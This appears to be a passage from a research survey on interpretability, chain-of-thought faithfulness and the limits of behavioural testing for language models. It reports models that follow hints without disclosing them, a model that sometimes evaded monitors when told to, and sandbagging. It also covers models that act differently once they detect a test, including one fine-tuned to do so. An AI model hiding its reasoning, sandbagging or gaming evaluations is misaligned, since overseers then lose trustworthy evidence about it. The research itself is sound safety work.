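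### What attribution graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is informal, and they don't define "satisfying". The examples in the paper are all successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model does on each prompt.

Error nodes are one cause of failure. They affect later features, but nobody can say what they represent or where they come from. Haiku refused one request, written in scrambled letters, for malware. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably been trained on little text like this. This is a serious weakness for investigating attacks on a model, because attackers often use unusual text on purpose.

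Fixing the attention weights hides another part of the computation. Suppose the phrase "Aunt Sally" appears in a text, and the word "Aunt" appears again later. The model attends to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt" the first time, and so predicts "Sally" again. The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction, but not why the model attended to it. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to features active on option B, but omits how the model identified 1945 as correct.

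The graphs also show only active features, although sometimes it matters that a feature is inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and other features switch them off when the model recognises a name. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher would need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but a standard graph does not include them. Researchers can get around this by comparing prompts about a known and an unknown person, such as Michael Jordan and "Michael Batkin", and looking for features active for only one of them.

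The labels researchers give to features can also be wrong. When the researchers looked only at ordinary text, they mistook the "6 plus 9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5. They noticed the mistake because they could test the feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. They couldn't do the same for a feature that seems to represent harmful requests, because there is no complete set of cases to test.

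The substitute also becomes less faithful as effects pass through more layers. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to the original model and the substitute, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the errors grew considerably over further layers. Connections between nearby layers are therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of connections through the whole model.

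Since then, Anthropic has released tools for building the graphs and used them on two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. Other teams can therefore check the method, but not the original results on Haiku, because its weights remain private.

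### Reading unspoken words from the activations

A simpler approach is to look for the intermediate answer and ignore the connections. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a tool for this, the Jacobian lens. It turns a vector from the middle of a model into a ranked list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later in the text.

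To build the lens for layer $\ell$, the researchers calculated how a small change in the vector $h_\ell$ at one position would change the final-layer vectors $h_{\text{final}}$ at the same and later positions. They averaged the results over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right].$$

Multiplying $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$ estimates the vector's typical effect on the final layer, and the model's usual last step converts this estimate into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A vector may lead to a certain word in one prompt for reasons peculiar to that prompt, but averaging over many texts keeps only the effects that are common across them.

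The main intervention is again a swap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens finds it in the model's middle layers. Each word has its own direction at each layer. The researchers measured how far the model's vector extends along the directions for "spider" and "ant", exchanged the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

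On 50 such two-step prompts, swapping the intermediate word for a random one of the same kind produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5. The "spider" direction might already contain a little of the answer "8", so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

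They also tested whether different parts of the model use the same representation. Replacing "France" with "China" in the model's vectors changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. However, only 76 of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers gave the expected answer, or 101 when the swaps were twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in a way that the lens doesn't capture.

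The model also doesn't necessarily use a word that appears in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. But when the researchers asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. Reading the lens alone would not have revealed this difference.

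The paper compares these representations to the "global workspace", a theory from neuroscience in which information becomes consciously accessible when many parts of the brain can use it. The comparison is about function, and the researchers take no position on whether models have experiences. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. The directions it identifies account for at most about 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations. The lens can show an intermediate step, such as "Texas" on the way to "Austin", but finding out how the model computed that step would take something like an attribution graph.

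### Different mechanisms behind the same answer

An explanation can pass every test that researchers have run and still not be the only one that would. A network with two neurons shows how this can happen. It receives two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

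The answer is "yes" if the output is above 0.5. One researcher might say that $h_1$ counts how many inputs are 1, and another that it only detects whether any are. To test their accounts, they could copy $h_1$ from one run and $h_2$ from another, and see what the network answers. There are six possible combinations, because $h_1$ can be 0, 1 or 2 and $h_2$ can be 0 or 1. Both accounts correctly predict the answer for all six.

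The two accounts differ only if the researchers look at the output before it becomes a yes or no. Changing $h_1$ from 1 to 2, with $h_2$ at 0, raises the output from 1 to 2. This is expected on the counting account. On the other account, the output should stay the same, since at least one input is 1 in both cases.

To study this problem, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions of this kind in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. More than one part of the same network could reproduce its behaviour, and the same part could have more than one interpretation. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not give a single explanation either, because several algorithms passed the usual causal tests and one algorithm could match several places in the network. Explanations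 of large models may be less ambiguous, since a large model's behaviour on many kinds of text rules out more candidates. But nobody can list all the candidates for a large model, so researchers may not know how many remain.

In other cases, two networks give the same answers and really do compute them differently. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied small networks that had learned to add numbers on a circle, as on a clock face. With twelve numbers, each step is 30 degrees. One algorithm, the Clock, adds the two angles, so that 2 and 4 become 60 + 120 = 180 degrees, which is 6. The other, the Pizza, finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which here lies at 90 degrees, and doubles its angle. In simplified form, with $\omega$ as the angle of one step, their scores for a candidate answer $c$ are

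$$\text{Clock: } \cos\omega(a+b-c), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\omega(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre of the circle. This distance is 0.87 for 2+4, 0.50 for 1+5 and zero for 0+6, although all three sums are 6. A network that uses the Pizza algorithm therefore needs several circles with different spacings, so that a pair that cancels out on one circle still gives a clear answer on another. Both kinds of network can reach near-perfect accuracy, but researchers can tell them apart by comparing their scores for pairs with the same sum but different distances.

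Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared small networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by picking the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained others to copy those images, using the usual automatic method. In the bred network for a skull, changing one weight could open or close the mouth while the skull stayed recognisable. In the trained network, similar changes tended to distort the picture in less meaningful ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal organisation fractured and entangled, and suggest that large models may have the same problem. They did not show this for language models, and networks that draw a single image are very different from a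 chat assistant. But the comparison shows that even an output correct in every pixel is little evidence of how well a network is organised inside.

Researchers' choices can also produce different explanations of the same model. Ameisen and colleagues built two graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The first used ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, and contained a seven-step path in which features for Copenhagen activated one another, along with features for Denmark that seemed to reinforce them. The second used features that can write to several layers, and it reduced all the Copenhagen features to a single early step. The second graph is easier to read, but it leaves out the reinforcing loop, if the model really has one.

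Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to change the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" can use any explanation that predicts the effect of the change. Predicting what the model will do on untested prompts requires more care, because two explanations that match on every tested prompt may differ on the next one.

The way to separate rival accounts is to find an intervention for which they predict different results, as Feucht and colleagues did with months. Similar tests would help with the other examples:

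| Rival accounts | Intervention | First account predicts | Second account predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku's "California" features stand for the state, or they simply promote "Sacramento" | Replace Texas with California, but ask for the state's largest city | Los Angeles | Sacramento, or no clear change |
| Haiku finds the last digit with a lookup table, or with separate cycles of 2 and 5 | Find a direction that separates odd from even sums and reverse it for 36+59 | No specific shift to even numbers | More probability for 94 and 96 |
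| Copenhagen features reinforce each other through "Denmark", or one early step is enough | Inhibit "Denmark" in the middle layers | Later Copenhagen features weaken | They stay about the same |

If researchers run the second test and can't find a direction that separates odd from even sums, the model may not have one, or their search may have missed it. To check that the search works, they could first try it on Llama, where the two neurons that track odd and even sums are already known.

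## Asking a model how it reached its answer

When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku how it added 36 and 59, it describes the method most people would use on paper. The blog post *Sabrina Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2025) quotes its explanation: "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1". That method is correct, but Lindsey and colleagues traced a different one, which combines a rough estimate of the sum with a separate path for the last digit.

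Training could easily produce this mismatch. People who write about addition nearly always describe carrying, so next-token training rewards a model for describing it. Training also rewards correct sums, however the model computes them. Neither reward depends on whether the description matches the computation, because the training text contains no record of the model's activations. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic’s Claude Thinks*, a popular explainer, gives a similar account and adds that the part of Claude that writes explanations has no access to the methods it uses for sums. The addition example doesn't establish that lack of access, because a wrong explanation is evidence that the model didn't use information about its own computation, but not that it couldn't.

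Investigators therefore have to check a model's explanation of itself, like any other behavioural evidence.

### Before the answer or after it

An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot affect that answer. The model can write the explanation from the question and the answer alone, as an outsider could. Attention also gives the model access to its activations from earlier in the text, so the explanation could draw on more than the words, but it does not have to.

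A model's thinking, which many papers call the chain of thought, is the text it writes before its answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues distinguished two roles for it in 2025. If a task, such as multiplying two long numbers, is too hard for a single pass through the layers, the model has to write down intermediate results, and the thinking is part of the computation. If the task is easy, the model may already have an answer before it starts to write, and the thinking may only justify it.

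One way to tell these apart is to cut the thinking short or insert a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 and found that the effect varied widely between tasks. Even when the answer depends on the thinking, the thinking can leave out other factors that influenced the answer. Researchers call thinking faithful if it reports the factors that influenced the answer, and they usually test this by adding a factor of their own.

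### The hint test

The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the thinking in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The result is the acknowledgement rate:

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer that acknowledge the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}.$$

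Switches that would have happened by chance, even without the hint, make a model look less faithful than it is. Suppose a model switches its answer on 200 questions and acknowledges the hint on 120 of them, a rate of 60 per cent. If 50 of the switches would have happened anyway, and the model mentioned the hint in none of those 50, its rate among the switches the hint caused is 120 out of 150, or 80 per cent.

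Researchers have several ways to reduce this problem. *CRoS* (2026) takes questions the model answers correctly without hints and adds hints that point to wrong answers. It also makes the questions open-ended, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) compares hints from a professor, a friend and a dog with a no-hint condition, and collects 200 to 500 responses to each question under each condition.

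*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) points out that a switch without an acknowledgement shows only that the answer differed when the hint was there and that the thinking didn't mention the hint. This doesn't prove that the model chose its answer first and then invented the reasoning. The hint might instead have made one line of argument seem more convincing, and the model might have followed that argument to its answer.

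### Results from 2025 and early 2026

The best-known results come from Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested two models in 2025. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. These rates are now of historical interest, because both models are old and the results depend heavily on how researchers run the test.

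*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of active parameters explained almost none of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its earlier score. Young's hints were more explicit, his criteria for an acknowledgement were broader, and the model's provider may have updated it, so the higher score doesn't show that the model had become more honest.

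Young also scored the same responses in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the thinking relied on the hint to reach its answer. The second method counted any phrase such as "the professor said" as an acknowledgement, and three other models judged the thinking without such a phrase.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and three judges |
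|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag beside the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has either the second-lowest acknowledgement rate or the highest, depending on the scoring rule. A model might write "the professor believes B, but let me work it out" and then argue for B. Its written thinking then includes the hint but no statement that the model relied on it. Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether that counts as acknowledgement, so a single rate means little without the scoring rule.

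Users who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, the thinking mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of cases, but the final answer did in only 28.6 per cent. Young takes this as a sign that models systematically suppress mention of the hint. But his prompt told them to select exactly one answer, so the final answers may leave out the hint just because they are short.

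### When the hint takes work to use

A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is B" without writing anything down. But if the hint is a calculation whose result identifies the answer, a model that can't do the calculation internally has to write out the steps, where a reader can see them. Emmons and colleagues found this pattern in Google's Gemini models.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested whether eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, acknowledged the hints they followed. They measured how often a model followed a hint to a wrong answer without acknowledging the hint, then subtracted how often it picked the same wrong answer with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. For hints that required a calculation, it fell close to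 zero for most models. Opus 4.8 still followed many of these harder hints, but almost always acknowledged them. The largest remaining difference was 17 points, for Qwen3.5-122B, which had received a different kind of hard hint. The difference for GPT-5.5 was 5 points, or three of its 60 questions.

Following hints and hiding them were separate tendencies. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but was about average at acknowledging them, while GPT-5.5 followed them only moderately often and was the least likely to acknowledge them. The experiment can't show why models followed fewer of the harder hints. The models may have been unable to work those hints out, or less willing to use them once they had to do so in writing.

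Dhoot and colleagues also measured how much each model needed to write, by comparing its accuracy at working out a hint with and without thinking. The need depended on both the model and the task. Thinking raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on hints that involved multiplying long numbers by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. Surprisingly, models mostly wrote out their use of a hint even when they didn't need to. This helps anyone who reads their thinking, but further training could remove the habit if it is unnecessary.

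In OLMo-3, a family of open models, how often the models followed hints and disclosed doing so changed during training. After training to imitate example answers, they followed hints most often but also disclosed this most often. In many cases they worked out the right answer, wrote that the hint disagreed, and said they would go with the hint anyway. After the next stage, which trained them on preferences between answers, they followed fewer hints but more often failed to disclose them. They tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as their own. These results come from a single model family, tested only with simple hints.

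### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI measures a related property it calls monitorability. A second model, the monitor, reads the first model's thinking and tries to determine something about its behaviour, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. The score is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves unflagged. A monitor that is right on 80 per cent of the first group and 90 per cent of the second scores 0.72, while one that flags every case scores zero.

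On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the release of GPT-6 Astra stated that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when nobody prompted the model to hide anything, its thinking was less informative than Sol's at most lengths. The main reason is that Astra writes less, and sometimes writes nothing or almost nothing before it answers. When both models wrote at length, the gap mostly closed, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its thinking looked independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers in the same test mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so the thinking doesn't always reveal more than the answer.

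Astra can also do much more without any thinking, which weakens the protection that Dhoot and colleagues found. Harder hints show up in the thinking only if the model can't work them out internally, and better models can work out more of them. OpenAI reports no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text. It concludes that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, but more tasks now fit that description.

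When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. The company stresses that its concerns rest largely on such tests, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring about Astra's behaviour, but the evidence for the drop in monitorability under ordinary conditions doesn't come from those tests.

### Testing for introspection

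The hint test changes the prompt, so the model can read what influenced it. In a harder test, researchers change only the activations, in a known way, then ask the model whether it detects a change and what the change is. If the model can answer correctly without inferring the change from its own output, it has some access to its internal state. Researchers call this access introspection in this context, and it implies nothing about consciousness.

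In Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), researchers injected a concept by adding its direction to the model's activations. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. The production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though their actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

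False alarms matter because a model that always claims to notice something will detect every injection. For yes-or-no answers, researchers can combine the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$ in one score:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{H-F}{2}.$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. A hit rate of 20 per cent with no false alarms gives 0.6.

Naming the concept isn't conclusive either. Adding a direction for "ocean" makes the model more likely to write "ocean" whatever the question is, so the word may come directly from the injection rather than from any awareness of it.

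In August 2026, Ferrara ran a stricter version on eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters (*Open-Weight Masked Introspection*). While a model processed an ordinary benchmark question, he altered part of its computation, for example by setting activations to zero or adding noise, and then asked it whether anything had changed. For comparison, he used sham runs with no alteration, random changes, and a separate copy of the model that saw only the visible text.

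No model reliably distinguished real alterations from shams. Qwen2.5-7B almost always answered that nothing had changed. Mistral-7B reported a change in 94.9 per cent of altered runs, but also in 89.5 per cent of sham runs. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the combined score was about 0.5007, and Ferrara calculates that the true advantage over guessing is below 0.15 percentage points.

The altered activations contained information that a model could be trained to report, so this result is more than a failure of the method. A probe that read the activations at the altered layer detected the alteration with 95.8 per cent accuracy in Qwen and 75.0 per cent in Mistral, and probes at later layers made no errors on the 48 test examples. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report such alterations, and it answered correctly in all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs. However, the copy may have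 learned only to say "yes" to one kind of disturbance, which is much less than a general ability to describe its own computation.

The ordinary Qwen's stated confidence was also a weak sign of the alteration. The model kept answering that nothing had changed, but its average confidence was 0.62 in altered runs and 0.86 in sham runs.

The study tested eight models, but all 11,216 pairs behind the tight bound come from Qwen and Mistral. In the test of all eight, the other six contributed between 10 and 88 pairs each. One of the six, Gemma-2-9B, was also in a further test, in which three models together gave 1,113 pairs and again scored close to chance. The other five gave too few pairs to rule out a modest ability. Most answers had to fit in 128 tokens, and one reasoning model often ran out of space before it replied. Ferrara, the preprint's sole author, tested no closed model and none larger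 than 15 billion parameters.

His results also don't refute Anthropic's, because the two studies asked models to notice different things. An injected concept such as "ocean" has a name, but a set of zeroed activations usually doesn't, and Ferrara couldn't test whether models could name what he had changed. The other work he cites has mixed results. Some researchers found that injections make models more likely to answer "yes" to any question, or that models confuse a change to their activations with a change to the prompt. Another group found that models could still detect an injection after the researchers had removed it.

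### When a self-report is useful

A model's self-report is useful evidence about its internals if it predicts the effect of an intervention better than an outside observer who cannot see those internals. Suppose researchers plan 200 changes to a model's activations. Before each one, they describe the change and ask the model how its answer will differ. An observer gets the same description and can read everything the model has written, but cannot see the activations. If the observer predicts 60 per cent of the new answers correctly and the model 62 per cent, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the model predicts 80 per cent correctly, it is probably using information that the observer lacks.

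The test is meaningful only if the observer is good. Ferrara proposes taking the best of three observers: a copy of the same model, a stronger model, and a classifier trained on the visible outputs. The main experiments used only the copy, the weakest of the three. Haiku's account of carrying the one would add nothing in such a test, since anyone who learned addition at school could have supplied it without seeing the model.

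A self-report can suggest what to check even if it does no better than the observer. If a model's thinking mentions the professor's opinion, a researcher can delete the opinion from the prompt, run it again and see whether the answer changes.

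## Using tests to judge what a model cannot or will not do

If deleting the professor's opinion reliably changes the model's answer, the opinion influenced the answer. Testers can establish this from behaviour alone, and they can settle some other questions just as firmly in the same way. A model that writes a working program has the ability to write that program. A single harmful answer disproves the claim that a model never gives one. Testers can also estimate how often the model fails on users' requests by testing it on a random sample of them.

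Developers and regulators often need to show that a model cannot do something dangerous, or that it never will. Tests are much worse at supporting these claims than at showing what a model can do. Thousands of passes can make a failure look unlikely, but how unlikely depends on how the testers chose the tests and whether the model behaves the same way outside them.

### No failures in 3,000 tests

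Suppose testers draw 3,000 requests at random from real use, and the model handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%.$$

A model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure may never fail, but its failure rate could also be about 0.1 per cent, which would mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses. For any large number $n$ of tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$ at 95 per cent confidence, so it takes about three million faultless tests to bring the bound down to one in a million.

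The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the testers wrote only 300 requests and worded each one in ten ways. If the model responds alike to all ten wordings of a request, the testers have effectively run 300 tests, and the bound is 1 per cent.

Judging a model by tests also assumes that real use resembles the tests, and it often doesn't. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) examines tests of whether a model can work out who or what a word such as "he" or "it" refers to. Language models did well on the standard versions but often failed when the context changed slightly.

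A simulation by Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, shows how far apart the two rates can be. A program has to cross a grid that contains deadly lava. In the test layouts, guardrails always surround the bridge, but in use they are there only half the time. One version of the program always avoids the lava. Another follows the safe path when it sees many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 runs in each setting, they failed at these rates:

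| Program | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Cautious only near guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The test results alone would put the 95 per cent upper bound on the second program's failure rate at about 0.014 per cent. Its failure rate in use is more than 3,000 times that. Santos-Grueiro wrote the shortcut rule himself, so the simulation isn't evidence of how often real models behave like this. It does show that even a huge sample can fail to reveal a high failure rate if every test has a feature that real use sometimes lacks.

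### Rules that agree on every test

The philosopher Saul Kripke used addition to argue that past answers never determine a single rule. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. The answer seems to be 125. But everything this person has done so far also fits another rule, which Kripke called "quus":

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both below } 57,\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

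By this rule the answer is 5. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models. However many benchmark questions a model answers correctly, its answers fit both the rule we hope it has learned and an unlimited number of quus-like rules.

One reply is that the model's weights already give it a disposition to answer 68 + 57 in a certain way. Barman and colleagues respond that we still don't know whether that disposition follows plus or quus. A tester can find out for 68 + 57 by asking the model, but still won't know how it would answer the sums nobody has asked it.

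A better reply is that training favours some rules over others, and that quus, with its arbitrary cut-off at 57, is a strange rule for a network to learn. But Barman and colleagues report something similar. Their models were nearly perfect at adding numbers up to the longest length in their training data, and accuracy collapsed beyond it. Of six published methods for encouraging a general rule, many helped with longer numbers, some of them a lot, but none removed the collapse. The cause may be fairly mundane, since other studies cited in the paper found that success on longer sums depends strongly on how a model represents the positions of digits, but the sums are just as unreliable for anyone who uses them.

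It is debatable whether Kripke's argument adds anything to the ordinary problem of induction. David Hume asked what justifies our expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Barman and colleagues say that Kripke's question is different, because he asked what makes one way of continuing from past cases the correct one. But someone who tests a model on addition already has a definition of addition and can check any sum against it. The only remaining doubt is whether the model will keep giving the right answers, which is Hume's problem. Kripke's question matters more for a word such as "harm". If a model has classified 10,000 cases of harm as people would, and is then given a case that people have never discussed, testers may have no agreed answer to compare with the model's.

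Santos-Grueiro gives the limit a mathematical form. His theorem has three assumptions:

1. Testers observe the model in a finite set of situations.
2. The model's behaviour may depend on cues that indicate whether it is in a test.
3. There are two possible models that behave identically in everything the tests cover and differently elsewhere.

It follows that no test of this kind can distinguish the two models. The third assumption already guarantees that such a pair exists, so the proof only has to confirm that identical behaviour produces identical data. Santos-Grueiro says that the result is conditional and not a universal impossibility. Someone who believes that training never produces one of these models when it could have produced the other can reject the third assumption without contradicting the theorem.

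To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to write "REFUSE" if its instructions announced an evaluation and "COMPLY" if they announced real use. It did this perfectly on new requests. But when he reworded the announcements, it gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, mostly because it wrote no valid label. The model had learned to react to particular wording rather than to the idea of a test. This existence proof is very limited, because he trained the model to switch and told it which setting it was in.

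The second assumption is where the problem departs from ordinary induction. A rock does not change because a geologist takes a sample, but a model's behaviour can depend on signs that someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with the same property, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only then. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed those cars. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on the effect from how much the cues reveal:

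$$V \le \sqrt{2I}.$$

Here $V$ is the most that the probability of any behaviour can differ between tests and real use. $I$ is the information, in natural-log units, that the model's input contains about whether it is in a test. Suppose tests and real use are equally common, and a yes-or-no cue lets the model guess whether it is in a test with 60 per cent accuracy. $I$ is then about 0.02, and a model that misbehaves in 1 per cent of tests could misbehave in up to 21 per cent of uses. To keep the difference to within one percentage point, the cue must allow no more than 50.5 per cent accuracy.

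The formula gives testers a target, but it is hard to apply. They could train a classifier to tell tests from real use. If it succeeds, the tests contain cues, but if it fails, a better classifier or the model itself might still detect some.

### Machines that finite tests can identify

For some machines, a finite number of tests can prove what the machine will always or never do. Edward Moore showed in 1956 that no finite experiment can single out one machine from all possible machines. But if the experimenter knows the maximum number of internal states, and the machine can get from any state to any other, a finite experiment can determine its behaviour completely.

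A machine with one button and a lamp shows why the number of states matters. At each press, the machine's current state determines whether the lamp flashes green or red and which state comes next. If the machine has at most ten states and the lamp has flashed green ten times in a row, the lamp will always flash green. By then the machine has been in every state it can reach, because once it returns to an earlier state it repeats the same cycle. Without a limit on the number of states, ten green flashes do not prove that the eleventh will be green, since a machine with eleven states could flash green ten times and then red.

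If the machine has two buttons and at most ten states, a tester who can reset it has to try all 1,024 sequences of ten presses to be sure that the lamp never flashes red. With ten buttons, there are 10 billion sequences. There is no general shortcut, because the machine might work like a combination lock, which gives the same response to every wrong sequence. Engineers later developed these ideas into conformance testing, which checks whether a device such as a network switch behaves as its design specifies. Their methods need far fewer tests when the device has no more states than the design, but the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of extra states the device might have.

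Santos-Grueiro compares tests of language models to conformance testing and writes that both leave untested paths unconstrained. That is too pessimistic about machines whose number of states has a known limit, but the known limits for language models are so large that he is right about them in practice. GPT-2, for example, is a finite machine if a program always picks the most probable token. Its input can contain up to 1,024 tokens from a list of 50,257, so about $10^{4814}$ inputs are possible. Many of them probably have the same effect on everything the model does next, which would make the actual number of states smaller, but nobody can identify them without already understanding the model.

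Even a small model can have a rare behaviour that tests miss. A simple rule that reacts to one particular string of five tokens is enough, since testers could never try all such strings. Models that act as agents have more possible states, because they can save notes to a file and read them days later. Moore's result therefore shows that more tests can't replace knowledge of how the machine works.

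### Why tests set a floor but no ceiling

A model may fail a test only because the tester asked in the wrong way, as when models couldn't recall facts they had stored. Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that AI evaluations therefore can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities.

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) gives a reason that concerns the evaluator instead. His theory starts from what the evaluator and the examinee can each tell apart. For example, an evaluator might distinguish red from green but see scarlet and crimson as the same colour. In what Mahran calls the echo test, this evaluator shows a card, and the examinee has to hold up a card that looks the same to the evaluator.

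An examinee that can't distinguish red from green has to give the same reply to both, so it can't avoid failing on one of them if the evaluator shows both. An examinee that can also distinguish scarlet from crimson can easily pass by replying exactly as someone with the evaluator's eyesight would. Passing proves that the examinee sees at least as finely as the evaluator, but it doesn't show how much more finely. Mahran proves that no test the evaluator can grade will show more than this about what the examinee can distinguish.

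A failure is ambiguous too. If the examinee is trying its best and knows what the evaluator can see, failing shows that it can't make some distinction. But an examinee that can make the distinction could also fail on purpose. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. If a strong model gives exactly the replies that a weaker model would give, no evaluator who sees only the replies can tell the two models apart.

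Real sandbagging is unlikely to be that exact. To imitate a weaker model convincingly, a strong model has to predict which mistakes the weaker one would make, and it may get them wrong. But an odd pattern of mistakes shows only that the tested model differs from the one the evaluator had in mind. It might be a different weak model rather than a strong one that is sandbagging.

Treating failure as a sign of concealment can also mislead evaluators. In Mahran's setting, a detector that flags everyone who fails the echo test flags every examinee whose eyesight really is poor, and never flags a sharp-eyed one that pretends to see only as well as the evaluator. Anyone who builds a sandbagging detector should therefore also test it on models that are in fact weak.

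The theory covers only examinees that always give the same reply to the same input (counting any random choice as part of the input) and remember nothing between questions. It shows that a suitable way to hide exists, but not that a given model could find it. It also concerns only the ability to tell things apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task. For example, a program that merely copies its input passes the echo test but can do nothing else.

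A developer who argues from tests alone that a model can't help someone build a weapon has to assume that the model performed as well as it could. Extra training on the task can make this assumption more plausible, though a model might still perform below its ability during that training. A firm limit on a model's abilities has to be based on something other than its answers, such as its size. A network with ten million 16-bit parameters cannot store 20 billion bits of facts, however it performs on tests.

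### Which inputs a model uses

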